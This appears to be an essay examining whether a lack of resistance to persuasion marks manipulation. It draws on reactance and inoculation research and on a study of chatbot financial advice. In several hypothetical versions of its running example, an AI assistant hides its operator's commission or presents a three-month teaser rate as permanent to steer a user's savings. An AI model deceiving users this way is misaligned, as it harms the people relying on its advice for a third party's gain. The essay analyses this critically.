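# When the absence of psychological resistance signals illegitimate influence

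## The question and the argument behind it

Psychological resistance is any reaction that works against an attempt to persuade. A person may get irritated, think of counterarguments, stop trusting the speaker or leave. Resistance is a nuisance for people running health campaigns, but it may also be useful, because people who resist often examine what they hear more closely. Moral philosophers, by contrast, ask which ways of changing someone's mind respect that person's standing to decide.

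Chatbots tend to be patient and friendly, and people now ask them for advice about money, health and much else. If friendliness stops people from pushing back, and pushing back is what leads them to check claims, then a friendly chatbot could change people's minds without their checking what it says. That possibility makes it easy to conclude that influence is suspect simply because it meets no resistance.

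### Mara's savings

Mara keeps her savings in an account that pays 2% a year. She asks a friendly AI assistant whether to move them to another account. The company that runs the assistant (its operator) earns a commission if she does.

Mara's situation is realistic. In December 2026, New York regulators were asking who pays when AI assistants recommend credit cards and bank accounts, according to the payments news site PYMNTS (*New York Regulators Examine the Business Behind AI Financial Advice*, 2026). Many people also consult AI about their finances. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) cites a survey of 836 British retail investors in which 54% had used AI to get investment information.

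Three features of Mara's conversation can vary.

- **Tone.** A warm assistant chats, sympathises and lets her take her time. A pushy one urges her to switch today and keeps returning to the subject after she has dropped it.
- **Motive.** The operator either discloses the commission or hides it.
- **Reasons.** In the sound version, the new account pays 4% and there is no catch. In the unsound version the 4% lasts three months and then falls to 1%, and the assistant presents it as permanent. Over the first year Mara would earn about 1.75%, less than she gets now.

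That makes eight cases.

| Tone | Commission | Reasons | At first sight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | Disclosed | Sound | Fine |
| Warm | Disclosed | Unsound | Wrong |
| Warm | Hidden | Sound | Unclear |
| Warm | Hidden | Unsound | Wrong |
| Pushy | Disclosed | Sound | Unclear |
| Pushy | Disclosed | Unsound | Wrong |
| Pushy | Hidden | Sound | Unclear, leaning wrong |
| Pushy | Hidden | Unsound | Wrong |

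Every case with unsound reasons looks wrong, even when the operator discloses the commission, because disclosing it does not excuse misstating the interest rate. Advice that is warm, open about the commission and based on sound reasons looks like good service.

The other three are harder. Pestering Mara with good reasons is annoying, but it is unclear whether it is anything worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists nagging among the tactics that people ordinarily call manipulation. Yet it also describes someone who keeps offering rational arguments after the listener has made clear that they are unwelcome, which seems to overstep without being manipulative. If the commission is hidden, Mara hears true reasons and ends up richer, but she lacks a fact she would have wanted when deciding how far to trust the advice. If the tone is also warm, she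 has nothing to complain about afterwards unless she finds out who got paid.

In this table, switching the assistant's tone from warm to pushy changes the verdicts surprisingly little, and where they differ, the warm assistant gets the better one. Someone who worries about missing resistance has to say nearly the opposite, that the pushy assistant may be safer for Mara because its pestering leads her to read the terms.

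### A real counterpart

Greubel and colleagues ran an online experiment that closely resembles Mara's situation. Participants set up a savings plan and then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same fictitious index. Provider A charged 2 units on each purchase and took 9% of the final value. Provider B charged 6 units and took 3%. Investing *x* units each period therefore yields (*x* − 2) × 0.91 under A and (*x* − 6) × 0.97 under B, each multiplied by the same market return. A yields more when *x* is below about 66.7, and B yields more when it is above, whatever the market does. Unlike most real financial choices, this one gave each participant one better option and one worse option, regardless of their taste for risk.

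Of the participants who chose alone, 64% picked the better provider. Others consulted a chatbot that the researchers had instructed, at random, to promote one of the two. Of these, 87% picked the better provider when the chatbot promoted it, and 34% did when the chatbot promoted the worse one.

The researchers also tested something like disclosure by telling another group that the chatbot was the bank's own and that a participant playing the bank would receive a bonus depending on what they chose. The results hardly changed, at 90% and 35%. This is weaker evidence against disclosure than it looks, because participants did not learn *which* choice paid the bonus and so had little idea what bias to correct for. Still, it seems fair to say, as Herweg does in the University of Bayreuth's *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026), that being open about the use of AI is not enough, and that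 what matters is the objectives built into the system and the economic interests behind it.

The experiment did not vary tone, and it measured choices rather than resistance, but cheerful wording does not seem to explain the chatbot's advantage. By a standard text-analysis measure, the human advisers wrote in more emotionally positive language than the chatbot. Lay advisers still influenced fewer people, with 80% choosing well when the adviser promoted the better provider and 49% when the adviser promoted the worse one.

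### Persuasion, manipulation, coercion

Persuasion uses communication to change what someone thinks or does, while leaving them free to refuse. Rational persuasion does this with relevant facts and sound reasons. Ethicists usually regard it as permissible because it appeals to a person's capacity for reason (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024, *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*).

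Kiener's encyclopedia article *Coercion* defines coercion as the use of force or threats to control what a person does. According to Anderson's *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion* (2010), most philosophers since Robert Nozick's 1969 work have concentrated on threats. If the operator threatened to freeze Mara's money unless she moved it, that would be coercion, but none of the eight cases goes that far.

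Manipulation is influence that is neither honest rational persuasion nor coercion, and that people usually think is wrong. Its exact definition is disputed, and the main candidates are hidden influence, trickery and pressure. Not all influence that falls outside persuasion and coercion is manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of dressing up for an interview. One good outfit gives the interviewer almost no information about what the candidate is like day to day, but it would be odd to call it manipulative. A friendly manner seems similar, because it gives Mara no reason to move her money but isn't enough by itself to manipulate her.

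Influence is legitimate if it respects the target's standing to decide for themselves, whether or not the result is good. Legitimacy in this sense depends on how the influence works, so legitimate influence can still lead to harm. El-Sayed and colleagues, who separate harm in the process of persuasion from harm in its outcome, imagine someone who is persuaded by good reasons to give a child a nutritious meal, with no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. Nothing was wrong with the persuasion. Illegitimate influence can also help someone. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but feels tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into sticking to her decision. Many people would say that the friend did right on balance, but that an honest way of helping would have been better. Calling an influence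 illegitimate therefore identifies a real fault, though other considerations can sometimes outweigh it. So Mara's extra interest does not settle whether the operator was entitled to hide its commission.

Legitimacy is also separate from effectiveness. The false claim about the interest rate is illegitimate even if Mara sees through it, and an honest argument does not become suspect because it works well. Ordinary people seem to distinguish legitimacy from effectiveness. In *Social Influence across conversational contexts*, Muir, Dewdney and colleagues (2025) asked 164 people in the UK to rate 40 influence techniques. The raters' placement of techniques on a scale from persuasion through manipulation to coercion was almost uncorrelated (0.03) with how well they thought the techniques would work on them.

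### The argument

The worry about missing resistance can now take the form of an argument:

1. Resistance normally makes people evaluate attempts to persuade them.
2. Warm AI delivery keeps resistance from arising.
3. So influence delivered this way gets through unevaluated.
4. Influence that the target could not notice and resist is illegitimate.
5. So warm AI delivery is illegitimate, and missing resistance is a sign of it.

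Premises 1 and 2 are claims about psychology. Reactance, the urge to restore a freedom that feels threatened, supports the first. When the assistant presses Mara to switch today, she feels she is losing the choice and looks for a catch. But resistance can also replace scrutiny. The same irritation could make her close the window without checking the offer and go on earning 2% when the 4% offer was genuine.

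The ratings that Muir and colleagues collected are suggestive evidence for premise 2. Of the 40 techniques, "be friendly and helpful" was rated the least harmful and the one whose user's intentions were hardest to detect. It also scored highest for expected success, narrowly ahead of giving logical reasons. Threats were rated very harmful and very obvious. The researchers infer that mild techniques may get past people's defences and make way for more harmful ones, as when a fraudster builds up a romance before asking for money. This inference rests on ratings of an imagined conversation with another person. The study did not test the techniques in real conversations or with a machine.

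El-Sayed and colleagues point out that a chatbot can adjust its approach to each reply in real time, and that a long exchange leaves room for persuasion in steps too small to notice. Mara might have eleven pleasant conversations about her finances, each making the new account seem slightly more natural, without ever hearing a pitch.

The move to step 3 is weaker than it looks. Even if resistance makes people evaluate, it does not follow that people without resistance fail to evaluate. Mara might check the terms because the sum is large, or because she checks everything. To reach step 3, a defender needs a much stronger claim than premise 1, namely that resistance is the main trigger for scrutiny.

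Some of the results from Bayreuth seem to support step 3. Participants who invested larger sums, and were on average more financially literate, chose the better provider 88% of the time without advice, but less than half the time when the chatbot promoted the worse one. These people could mostly find the right answer but gave it up. Perhaps they stopped evaluating once a confident adviser joined the conversation, or perhaps they did evaluate and were persuaded by a good-sounding case for the wrong fund. Greubel and colleagues found some indirect support for the second explanation when they had a language model rate how persuasive each conversation was. Controlling for those ratings shrank the chatbot's lead over human advisers from 12.2 percentage points to 2.2, or to 6.3 when the analysis also controlled for style of language. However, the analysis was exploratory, and participants may have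 been persuaded by conversations they didn't evaluate.

Premise 4 is a moral claim, and no experiment can establish it. It also depends on what a person *could not* do, while step 3 establishes only what they *did not* do. Someone who signs a contract without reading it has not evaluated it, but they could have. If Mara could have asked who earns what from her decision and got a straight answer, premise 4 does not cover her case just because she didn't ask. The defender must show that warmth takes away the ability to resist, or at least makes using it unreasonably hard. Also, not everyone draws the moral line at whether a person can resist. El-Sayed and colleagues define persuasion in general as influence that a person can, at least in theory, resist, and they count manipulation as one kind of persuasion, so on their definitions an influence can be both resistible and manipulative.

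The conclusion has two parts, a verdict on warm delivery and a claim about evidence, and either could be true without the other. The blanket verdict would condemn even the friendly assistant that discloses its commission and gives Mara good reasons. Someone could reject that verdict and still think that an unusually easy yes is a reason for a second look.

### Why resistance might be missing

If someone agrees easily, what we can infer from that depends on why they agreed. Suppose Mara reads the recommendation, thanks the assistant and moves her money. Her easy agreement could have at least five explanations.

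- **She already agreed.** She had meant to switch for months and wanted someone to confirm it.
- **The reasons are good.** She considered them and found nothing to object to.
- **She trusts the source.** The assistant's earlier advice turned out well, so she does not go over this recommendation line by line.
- **The attempt went unnoticed.** She took the conversation for neutral information and had no idea that anyone stood to gain from her decision.
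- **Something disarmed her.** She had a doubt, or would have had one, but the assistant was so kind that raising it felt rude, or the pleasantness of the exchange lowered her guard.

The argument works only if Mara's lack of resistance came from trust or from being disarmed. If she already agreed, the assistant hardly influenced her, and if she weighed good reasons and accepted them, she used her own judgement. Trust is harder to classify. If it rests on a record of good advice, Mara has evaluated the adviser instead of the message, as people often do with doctors and mechanics. If it rests only on the assistant's manner, it is hard to distinguish from being disarmed.

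Behaviour alone often won't distinguish these explanations. In the version of the Bayreuth experiment with the bank's chatbot, participants knew that the bank had a stake in their choice, yet about 65% chose the worse fund when the chatbot promoted it, compared with 36% of those who chose alone. An unnoticed motive can therefore explain at most part of the result. Participants may have trusted the chatbot, found its case convincing or let their guard down, and any of these could lead to the same choice.

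## What psychological resistance is and what sets it off

Like her easy yes, a refusal from Mara could have several explanations. She might close the window because the assistant's nagging annoys her, because she notices a flaw in its argument, because she guesses that someone earns a commission, or because she doubts that a chatbot knows much about savings accounts. Under Premise 1, all of these reactions count as resistance, and resistance is supposed to make people evaluate what they hear. But different things set them off, and some are much more closely tied to evaluation than others.

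### Brehm's theory

The psychologist Jack Brehm published the theory of reactance in 1966. *Don't Tread on Me* (Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research since then and lays out the theory in four steps, which in Mara's case go as follows.

1. Mara believes that she has a certain freedom. She knows that she can leave her money where it is, she feels able to do so, and it matters to her.
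2. She perceives a threat to that freedom. A threat makes a freedom harder to use without removing it, and an attempt to persuade her can be enough.
3. The threat arouses reactance, an unpleasant urge to get the freedom back.
4. She acts on the urge. She can do it directly, by keeping her money in the old account, or indirectly, by running down the assistant or cheering on a friend who ignored the same advice.

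The option under threat also tends to become more attractive, so the 2% account may look better to Mara after the sales pitch than before. Sometimes people even do more of what the message discouraged, which researchers call a boomerang effect. The review gives the example of a study in which American college students drank more after the legal drinking age rose from 18 to 21.

The four steps can occur without a malicious threat or bad advice. Even a kindness can arouse reactance if it comes with pressure to return the favour.

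Commands make the reaction stronger. In a typical experiment, one group reads a message full of words like "must" and "ought", while another reads similar advice softened with "perhaps" and "maybe". People also react more when the intention to persuade is obvious, and when the speaker has power over them or seems to be an authority. Brehm also expected a stronger reaction when a threat covers a larger share of someone's freedoms or when nothing else would meet the same need, but few researchers have followed up on either idea.

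Some people are more prone to reactance than others. In one study that Rosenberg and colleagues describe, a message presenting COVID-19 vaccination as mandatory produced more reactance than one presenting it as voluntary, but only among people already prone to see their freedom as under threat. Reactance also depends on circumstances. Schumpe and Leander (2025), in *Rebels for a Reason*, draw on Brehm's later work on motivation, which implies that reactance is weakest when the lost freedom is either very easy or impossible to regain. Mara can end the conversation with one click, so even a pushy assistant may not provoke much reactance in her.

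The reaction is fairly easy to calm. Adding "the choice is yours" to the end of a message can do it, and adding "but you are free to refuse" to a request can make people more likely to comply. Offering more than one way to comply also helps. In an experiment with 814 people, reported in *Antecedents to psychological reactance* (2015), having a choice reduced reactance most when the rest of the message was threatening. A polite chatbot does many of these things by default, but only experiments on chatbots can show whether its politeness weakens scrutiny.

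Reactance may not protect the vulnerable. Rosenberg and Siegel found in 2021 that people who felt safe and certain beforehand reacted most strongly to a controlling message, while people who felt uncertain reacted no more to it than to a supportive one. If the same is true of financial decisions, the customers who are most unsure of what they are doing will be the least likely to resist pressure.

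### What researchers measure

Brehm thought nobody could measure reactance directly, and for decades researchers inferred it from what people did afterwards. In 2005, communication researchers James Dillard and Lijiang Shen tested four models of it and found the most support for one that treats reactance as a blend of anger and negative thoughts about the message. Most persuasion researchers now measure it that way.

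In *When Visual Communication Backfires*, Bünzli, Dillard and colleagues (2025) showed 240 Swiss residents advertisements urging them to use public transport instead of cars. To measure the felt threat to freedom, they asked people how far they agreed that the image had tried to make a decision for them, manipulate them or pressure them. People then rated how angry, annoyed and aggravated they felt, and typed in the thoughts they had had. Coders classed these thoughts as supportive, neutral or critical. The researchers expressed the anger rating and the number of critical thoughts as standard deviations from their respective averages, then took the mean of the two.

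Two advertisements for taking the train used the same text but showed a man looking either angry or happy. The angry face raised the threat people felt from 2.07 to 2.62 on a five-point scale. Since the argument was the same in both, people were reacting to the manner in which it was presented. Photographing someone from below instead of at eye level also raised the felt threat, from 2.36 to 2.61. A second experiment with 259 people again found that such changes to the picture made people feel more threatened.

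The coders counted "I do not let anyone tell me how to travel" as one critical thought. They would have counted a careful objection to the claim about car emissions the same way. A high reactance score therefore doesn't show whether someone examined the message or just took offence at it, and this limitation matters a lot for premise 1.

Schumpe and Leander point out that the urge to restore freedom, the motivational part of the theory, remains largely an assumption, because researchers infer it from the feelings and thoughts they measure. The order of events has better support. In *Pushing Reactance Theory*, Zhou, Li and Dillard (2025) tested Brehm's proposed sequence, in which a felt threat leads to reactance, against its logical alternatives in an experiment with 955 people, and Brehm's sequence did clearly better.

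### How strong the effects are

The most recent meta-analysis, Li and Shi's *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025), pooled 33 studies published between 2005 and 2024. It reports correlations, which run from 0 for no relationship to 1 (or −1) for a perfect one.

| Relationship | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Forceful instead of mild language, and anger | 0.21 |
| Forceful instead of mild language, and negative thoughts | 0.17 |
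| Forceful instead of mild language, and reactance overall | 0.20 |
| Anger, and being persuaded | −0.23 |
| Negative thoughts, and being persuaded | −0.18 |

These effects are modest. With a correlation of 0.20, a person who reads the forceful version will be more reactant than a person who reads the mild one about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the version made no difference.

Forceful wording is even more weakly related to persuasion, because its effect is indirect. If it put people off only by making them angry, its correlation with persuasion would be about 0.21 × −0.23, or −0.05. Including negative thoughts would probably not add much, since they overlap with anger. So a persuader who only removes the bossy wording should expect a small gain on average. That gain seems too small to explain the chatbot's much larger influence in the Bayreuth experiment.

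Even the −0.05 figure assumes that the second link, between anger and rejecting the advice, is entirely causal. Researchers can randomly assign people to read forceful or mild language, but they can't randomly assign them to be angry. Someone who already dislikes the advice may get angry and reject it for that reason, in which case the anger explains less of the rejection than the correlation suggests.

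Averages may also hide strong reactions in particular people or settings. *Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) combined 35 studies of health messages with 10,658 participants and found results that broadly fit the theory but varied a lot from study to study. According to *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* (Petrova, 2026), this analysis found a consistent but fairly weak link between reactance and persuasion. The number of forceful features in a message, such as the word "must", did not predict how strongly people reacted.

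### Other ways of resisting

Reactance is easy to confuse with three other reactions that might also lead Mara to turn the assistant down.

| Reaction | What sets it off | What Mara might think |
|---|---|---|
| Reactance | A felt threat to freedom | "Stop telling me what to do with my money" |
| Counterarguing | A clash with what she already believes | "Rates like that usually expire" |
| Persuasion knowledge | A tactic or motive that she recognises | "Someone must be earning a commission" |
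| Epistemic vigilance | The risk of being misinformed | "Does this thing know what it's talking about?" |

Counterarguing means thinking of reasons against a message. Fransen, Smit and Verlegh (2015), in *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, explain that it starts when people compare new information with their existing beliefs and notice a mismatch. This can happen without anger, but *Resistance strategies and attitude certainty in persuasion* suggests that it may require knowledge of the subject. Mara can resent the pressure without being able to think of an objection to the offer, while a calm accountant could identify its flaws. Reactance and counterarguing are hard to separate in the data because Dillard and Shen's measure of reactance includes negative thoughts. A study that uses the combined score can't show that reactance *causes* people to counterargue, since counterarguing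 is already part of the score.

Persuasion knowledge is what people know about persuaders' goals and tactics and how to deal with them. The term comes from *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994), which focuses on consumers and marketers and suggests that people use selling attempts to refine their view of both the product and the seller. This knowledge can lead someone to accept an offer as well as refuse it. Mara might think, "of course they earn a commission, but 4% is 4%". People can only use this knowledge if they recognise that persuasion is going on. Williams, Fitzsimons and Block (2004) note that they are more likely to apply it to open attempts at persuasion than to influences they are unaware of. Mara may be irritated by a pushy assistant but not know what to be suspicious about if its commission is hidden. A polite assistant that discloses its commission may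 make her suspicious without irritating her.

Epistemic vigilance causes the most trouble for the argument about missing resistance. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) propose that people have a set of mental mechanisms that guard against misinformation. Some assess the source, particularly whether a speaker is competent and means well. Others assess the content, such as whether a claim fits with what the listener already knows. The judgement can be specific. In one of their examples, a person might generally trust Joan about Japanese prints, but less when she is selling one. Mara would be vigilant in this sense if she trusted the assistant to explain compound interest but not to recommend a bank that pays the assistant's operator.

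Sperber and colleagues compare vigilance to walking through a crowd. People mostly trust strangers not to bump into them, but they also watch where everyone is going, usually without realizing it, and pay more attention when somebody behaves oddly. On this view, vigilance is compatible with trust. It starts whenever someone tells us something, along with the effort to understand it, and doesn't require the listener to be annoyed first.

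On a rival view, people believe what they hear by default and check it only later, if at all. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues had people read made-up facts such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. When a distraction interrupted the signal, people tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that the participants had no reason to care what a Monishna is. They cite later experiments in which the automatic acceptance disappeared for statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father".

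This reply seems convincing but incomplete. It counts against the claim that resistance is the main trigger for scrutiny, which the argument needs to get from premise 1 to step 3. If people check claims when the truth matters to them, they won't stop checking just because an assistant is polite and doesn't annoy them, and Mara's savings matter to her much more than a Monishna does. But people can be vigilant and still judge badly. Sperber and colleagues also report that people form an impression of whether a face is trustworthy within a tenth of a second, and that even trained observers are bad at spotting lies from a speaker's behaviour. If Mara takes friendliness as a sign that the assistant means well, its warmth could mislead her vigilance directly, without reactance playing any part.

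### A better offer or less resistance

Persuaders can make a change more appealing or reduce a person's resistance to it. Knowles and Linn (2004), in *Resistance and Persuasion*, call the first approach an "alpha" strategy and the second an "omega" strategy. Raising the rate on Mara's new account from 4% to 4.5% would be an alpha strategy, while telling her that there is no rush and it's entirely up to her would be an omega strategy.

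Some omega strategies are a bit sinister. A press release on Knowles's research (Newswise, 2002) lists distracting people's resistance, using it up and turning it against itself. Rosenberg and colleagues describe a later version in which people first read an irritating decoy message and vent their reactance on it, so they show less reactance to the message that follows.

But reducing resistance can also mean dealing with its cause. Suppose Mara hesitates because the new account charges a fee for withdrawals. The bank could abolish the fee, or the assistant could chat about her holiday plans until she forgets to ask about it. Both reduce her resistance, but only abolishing the fee removes her reason for hesitating. Telling her "the choice is yours" is harder to classify. It is true, and it may address a real worry that she is being pressured, but it gives her no information about the account.

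Knowles argued that customers are less likely to regret a decision later if the seller has reduced their resistance. That is plausible if the seller has dealt with their reasons for resisting. But if Mara's resistance would have led her to discover that the 4% lasts only three months, she will regret her decision in month four.

Knowles and Linn list scrutiny as one form of resistance, alongside reactance, distrust and inertia. If premise 1 uses "resistance" that broadly, it is partly true by definition, because people who scrutinise a message are evaluating it. The premise then doesn't support the claim that *irritation* makes people evaluate, and the worry about an assistant that irritates nobody depends on that claim.

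### Pressure and falsehood

People feel reactance when they sense a threat to their freedom. The main problem with treating it as a safeguard is that a false statement need not threaten anyone's freedom, so it may not provoke reactance.

In one version, the assistant tells Mara that she must move her money today and that only a fool would settle for 2%. The advice is right, since the new account pays 4% with no catch. But Mara gets annoyed, closes the window and leaves her money where it is, which costs her about $200 a year.

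In the other version it is polite but wrong. It says that she might like to consider a 4% account, that plenty of people are happy where they are, and that the choice is hers, but it leaves out that the rate drops to 1% after three months. She feels no resistance, so she moves her money. She earns about $25 less in the first year than if she had stayed put, and about $100 less in each year after that if she doesn't move the money back.

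Reactance misleads her in both cases because she reacts to the assistant's tone, while her gain or loss depends on the interest rate. With these numbers, rejecting the good advice is the more expensive mistake, though other numbers could reverse that.

Research on real messages gives some reason to think that people react against the truth. Fransen and colleagues note that people often perceive persuasion as a threat to their freedom even when it is in their own interest. In *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives*, Rode, Dent and Ditto (2022) examined whether conservatives react against being told, accurately, that climate scientists agree. They combined 20 experiments with 19,200 participants and found no evidence that the messages backfire overall. So some people may react against a true message without it doing net harm, which fits the modest averages that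 Li and Shi found.

Much of the reactance literature is about people resisting *good* advice. The studies that Ma and colleagues combined dealt with health topics such as quitting smoking and drinking less. Researchers in this field mostly treat reactance as an obstacle, and they have collected little evidence on how well it protects people from bad advice.

A defender of premise 1 could reply that irritation at being hurried may be a useful warning outside the laboratory, even though it doesn't respond to falsehood as such, because someone with a bad deal to sell has more reason to hurry the customer. That may well be right about some kinds of selling. But it makes reactance useful only while sellers of bad offers stay pushy, and a seller that can adopt any tone with equal ease has little reason to.

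### Whether a crude alarm buys time

A better defence is that reactance perhaps works like a smoke alarm, which goes off for burnt toast as well as house fires but gets people into the kitchen to check. It needn't identify bad advice if it makes Mara stop for long enough to read the terms. She would then reject the unsound offer, and she could still come back to the sound one.

Fransen and colleagues report that warning people about an attempt to persuade them works better when the message comes longer after the warning, because they have time to come up with counterarguments. (Warnings are also part of inoculation, which builds up resistance in advance.) So time does seem to help people think, at least of objections. But Mara needs to find out whether the account is any good, and more objections could lead her to turn down the sound offer as well.

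Other findings suggest that people who feel reactance don't assess the situation very fairly. Schumpe and Leander cite evidence that reactance draws attention to information that helps people defy the message. Rosenberg and colleagues cite work in which reactance biased people's later thoughts and evaluations. They also describe a proposed "reactive spiral", in which anger left over from one threat makes people more sensitive to the next. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, advisers received a request for help, and the more reactance they felt, the worse their advice was. Giving advice isn't the same as assessing it, but this result gives little reason to think that reactance improves people's thinking.

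Fransen and colleagues describe dismissing the source as a low-effort alternative to counterarguing, since it requires attention to only one thing. Mara can decide that the assistant is a shill and never read the account's terms. The researchers expect careful scrutiny to come mainly from a different motive, the fear of being deceived, though they knew of no study that had tested which motives lead to which kinds of resistance. If they are right, it is suspicion that gets Mara to check the interest rate, and an assistant could arouse suspicion without being forceful.

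Researchers could test a prediction of the smoke-alarm defence by giving people either sound or unsound advice, in either a blunt or a polite tone, and counting how many follow it in each of the four groups. The key measure is the gap between the share who follow the sound advice and the share who follow the unsound advice, which shows how well people tell the two apart. The figures below are invented to show what different results would mean.

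| Result | Follow sound advice | Follow unsound advice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite tone | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Blunt tone, if reactance leads to scrutiny | 75% | 35% | 40 points |
| Blunt tone, if reactance is only defiance | 60% | 40% | 20 points |

Fewer people fall for the bad advice with either blunt result, so a study that tested only bad advice could mistake defiance for good judgement. The correlations in the meta-analyses can't distinguish the two either, because they relate reactance to whether people were persuaded, not to whether they were right to be. Researchers would also want to record whether people opened the terms, how long they spent on them, and whether those who walked away from the sound offer came back to it.

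A useful additional group would receive the polite advice and then have to wait ten minutes before deciding. If they tell good advice from bad as well as the irritated group does, the benefit comes from the extra time rather than the irritation, and a compulsory pause would protect Mara as well as a rude assistant would.

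## Inoculation, warnings and disclosed intent

A compulsory pause can help Mara only after the sales talk has begun. Psychologists have also tried to prepare people in advance, by warning them of an attack on one of their beliefs and refuting a weak version of that attack. They call this inoculation, by analogy with a vaccine. The theory implies that people who never meet opposition become easy to persuade, and a friendly chatbot offers very little opposition.

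### Beliefs that nobody attacks

William McGuire's *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (1961) starts from the idea that people protect their beliefs mainly by avoiding counterarguments. This keeps them confident, but it gives them no reason to work out a defence and no practice in using one. When a strong counterargument reaches them, they have little to say against it.

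McGuire expected the weakness to be greatest in cultural truisms, beliefs so widely shared that hardly anyone hears them questioned. Vinson's *Resistance to Persuasion* (1978) describes the first experiment, which McGuire and Papageorgis published in 1961. They used four health beliefs, including that people should brush their teeth after every meal and that everyone should have a yearly chest X-ray. At least three quarters of the students they surveyed had marked the top of a 15-point agreement scale.

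The researchers told the students they were taking a test of analytical thinking. For some beliefs, the students worked on a *supportive* defence, which gave only reasons in favour, and for others a *refutational* defence, which mentioned objections and answered them. Some read finished essays, while others wrote the arguments themselves. Two days later they read a short essay attacking the belief. Other groups skipped the defence, the attack or both.

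| Defence | Average belief without an attack | Average belief after an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.62 | 6.64 |
| Supportive | 14.3 | 7.39 |
| Refutational | 13.9 | 10.3 |

(For the last figure Vinson prints 10.22, but the four group averages behind it come to 10.32.)

Without any defence, one short essay lowered belief by about six points. The refutational defence prevented about 60% of that loss. The supportive defence prevented about an eighth, which could easily be due to chance.

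The middle column shows that students who had read or written only supporting arguments were the most confident of all until someone disagreed with them. This pattern became known as the "paper tiger" effect. If Mara feels very sure about the new account after a series of pleasant, one-sided conversations, her certainty is weak evidence that her view would survive an objection.

### Sixty years of further tests

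*Sixty Years Later* (Fransen, Mollen and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 679 Dutch students, using one belief about antibiotics and one about investing in education. The attack came two to seven days after the defence. Belief fell by 2.22 points among students with no defence, 2.40 after a supportive defence and 1.40 after a refutational one. Students given the supportive defence again started the most confident, and their belief fell the most.

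Inoculation therefore prevented a bit over a third of the loss, less than in 1961. This figure may slightly overstate the benefit, because the inoculated students started a little lower. After the attack they scored 11.51, against 10.91 for the students with no defence, a gap of 0.60 points. The benefit came mostly from the education topic. On antibiotics, inoculated students did not resist the attack significantly better than students with no defence.

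Fransen and colleagues compare their results with a 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains, in which inoculated people resisted more than untreated people by about 0.4 standard deviations, and more than people given a supportive defence by about 0.2. This means an inoculated person will resist more than an untreated person about 62% of the time, and more than a person given a supportive defence about 56% of the time. Only about half of the pooled studies compared inoculation with a supportive defence, although that is the comparison that tests McGuire's distinctive claim.

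That claim may also apply to fewer beliefs than it used to. When the Dutch researchers tested the original truisms on students, no truism reached an average of 13. Vinson had the same problem by 1978, when only a quarter of answers about toothbrushing were at the top of the scale. Vinson also describes experiments by Pryor and Steinfatt in which supportive arguments protected strongly held beliefs as well as refutations did. Students probably already knew of objections to these beliefs and didn't need an essay to alert them.

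Most people have heard that banks advertise rates that don't last, but Mara may be less prepared to doubt that her assistant reads those rates correctly, especially if she has used it for a year without noticing a mistake. A belief like that could be closer to a truism today than any belief about dental care.

### Threat and refutation

Inoculation has two parts. People must first realise that their belief is vulnerable, which motivates them to defend it. Researchers call this realisation "threat", though in reactance theory the word refers to a threat to a freedom rather than to a belief. Mara could feel this kind of threat while reading a polite newspaper article about misleading savings rates.

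The other part is prepared refutation, meaning answers to objections. It seems to account for much of the effect, since being on guard doesn't help people much if they can't think of a reply. In the 1961 experiment, students who read finished refutations scored about 11.3 after the attack, while those who had to write their own scored about 9.3.

Warning people that a belief will be attacked can give them some of the motivation to defend it when the defence itself does not. In a 1962 experiment that Vinson describes, McGuire and Papageorgis told some students in advance that an attack was coming. Average belief after the attack was 11.67 with the warning and 10.93 without it. Only students with supportive defences benefited, because they already had arguments to use but had no reason before the warning to think they would need them.

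Reassurance can lower resistance. Anderson and McGuire found in 1965 that supportive arguments protected students less when reassurance came first, apparently because it left them overconfident. This is about the closest the early research comes to the worry about friendly chatbots. But the study concerned confidence in a belief, and an assistant can be friendly without telling Mara that her beliefs are safe.

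McGuire's experiments suggest that a prepared defence can work even when an attack does not feel like one, at least when the attack openly contradicts something a person believes. McGuire hid the persuasive purpose of the essays by having students underline the key clause in each paragraph, supposedly for a test that would help select government staff. The refutations still worked against attacks that calmly reported that modern research was casting doubt on the students' belief.

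A chatbot can mislead someone without triggering a defence she has learned. Suppose Mara has read an article on teaser rates and knows how to answer someone who says that the small print doesn't matter. The assistant never says this. It tells her that the account pays 4% and leaves out that the rate is temporary. Nothing it says contradicts what she believes, so she has no cue to use what she learned. A rude assistant could get the same result by leaving out the same fact, so warmth matters only if it makes her less likely to ask what is missing.

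### Resistance or suspicion

Inoculation protects a belief whether or not it is true. The students who resisted arguments against yearly chest X-rays for everyone were defending advice that doctors have since stopped giving. Researchers usually choose beliefs they think are right, but the method does not require this.

A related objection is that some inoculation makes people suspicious of everything, and the early experiments give this some support. In one of them, Vinson reports, students rated the credibility of the attacking arguments on a scale with a maximum of 70. Those with no defence gave them 53.69, and those who had already seen the same arguments refuted gave them 45.20. Students who had seen different arguments refuted gave ratings about as low as the second group's, although they had learned nothing about the arguments they were rating.

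Other results show a more selective effect. In McGuire's experiment with 168 University of Illinois students, a refutational defence gave almost complete protection against the arguments it had answered, with belief at 12.16 compared with 12.44 when there was no attack. It gave no protection against new arguments, which left belief at 9.96, compared with 9.94 for students with no defence. If the defence had worked by making students more suspicious in general, it should have helped against both.

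The time between defence and attack may explain the difference. The Illinois students received both in a single session. In the experiment with the credibility ratings, the attack came a week after the defence, and a refutational defence did protect against new arguments. McGuire thought that students who had discovered a weakness in their belief used the week to collect reasons to support the belief. That would be a healthy sort of resistance, but there is little direct evidence for it. When students listed their own arguments against the attack, the inoculated ones produced slightly more, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

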